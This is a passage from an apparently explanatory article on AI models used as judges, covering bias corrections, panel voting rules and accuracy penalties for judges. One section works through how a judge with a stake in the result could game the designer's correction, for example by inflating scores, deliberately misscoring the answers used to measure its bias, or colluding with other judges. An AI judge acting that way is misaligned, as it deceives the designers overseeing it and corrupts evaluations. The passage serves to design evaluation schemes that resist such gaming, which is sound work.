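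People can rate items alongside the models as well as supply labels. In the headline study, weights that differed by topic reduced the models' racial gap on genuine headlines from 0.24 to 0.14, but groups of models and people reduced it to 0.05. Individually, the people were less accurate than the models, but they made different mistakes. However, people then have to rate every new item, which AI panels are supposed to avoid.

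### When judges know about the correction

All these corrections assume that judges keep reporting as they did before. A judge that is only biased probably will, but a judge with a stake in the result can adjust. Suppose a designer finds that a judge's scores are 0.10 too high and subtracts 0.10 from its later scores. If the panel uses the median and the judge's target is 0.80, the judge can report 0.90, which the correction turns back into 0.80. The judge has no reason to report more than 0.90, so the median still prevents exaggeration, but the correction achieves nothing.

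The judge can do even better if it can identify the answers the designer uses to measure its bias. By scoring those answers 0.10 too low, it can cause the designer to add 0.10 to every later score.

A judge's bias could also affect only the invalid comments of a model it favours. Suppose the judge in the regression example catches 25% of invalid comments from most models but none from the favoured one. If 90% of that model's comments are valid, the judge accepts 97.3% of all its comments instead of 94.8%. The formula then gives a value slightly above 1, so the model appears to be perfect.

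Under the minority veto, a single judge that cares only about the verdict has no reason to lie, because its vote can only push the verdict the way it votes. But any four judges acting together can reject whatever they like, whereas it takes seven to do so under the majority rule, which requires eight votes to accept.

There is little evidence that ordinary AI judges would try any of this. When Rilke and Sliwka told GPT-5-mini that its rating would determine a worker's bonus, its ratings did not change, while people in the same position gave about 10 points more out of 100. Telling a model about its bias can still change its scores in unplanned ways. Corsi and colleagues tested an instruction meant to stop AI markers from bunching their marks in the middle. It made no model more accurate, and it slightly lowered the marks of Claude and GPT-5.4, which were already too low. A correction fitted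 before such an instruction was added would be slightly off afterwards.

### Rewarding judges for accuracy

A designer can instead give judges an incentive to be accurate. The designer carefully checks some answers and penalises each judge by the squared difference between its report and the checked score. If this penalty is a judge's only incentive, the judge does best by reporting its honest assessment. For an AI model, the penalty could be part of the training reward.

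If the judge also cares about the combined score, it will trade one against the other. Let *d* be the distance between the judge's target and the mean that would result if it reported honestly. Suppose its loss is the squared distance between the result and its target, plus λ times the squared distance between its report and its honest assessment. Setting the derivative to zero gives

exaggeration = *nd* / (1 + λ*n*²)

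If the designer checks one answer in 25, and an error in a checked answer counts against the judge as much as missing its target by the same amount, λ is 0.04. The table gives the exaggeration for *d* = 0.04, ignoring the ends of the scale.

| λ | 5 judges | 25 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no checks) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |

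Judges exaggerate more as the panel grows, unless their reports are checked. With checks, exaggeration falls once the panel is large enough, because each judge still receives the full penalty for exaggerating, while its report hardly changes the mean. Occasional checks can therefore remove most of the incentive to exaggerate, but they remove all of it only if the judge has no stake in the result.

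This works only if the judge cannot tell which answers the designer will check. The form of the penalty also affects which report is best for the judge. Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to an answer deserving 0.90 and a 40% probability to it deserving 0.20. If the penalty is the squared distance from the checked score, the judge's best report is its average estimate, 0.62. If the penalty is the distance without squaring, its best report is 0.90, so this penalty encourages extreme reports.

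The scores used to check the judges also have to come from outside the panel. If the designer compares judges with the panel's own median, a judge does best by predicting the others' errors and repeating them. Another AI model may not be a good enough checker unless it has the correct answer. The judges Guerra and colleagues tested rated 97.5% of correct responses 4 or 5 out of 5 when they could see the correct answer, but only 73.3% when they could not.
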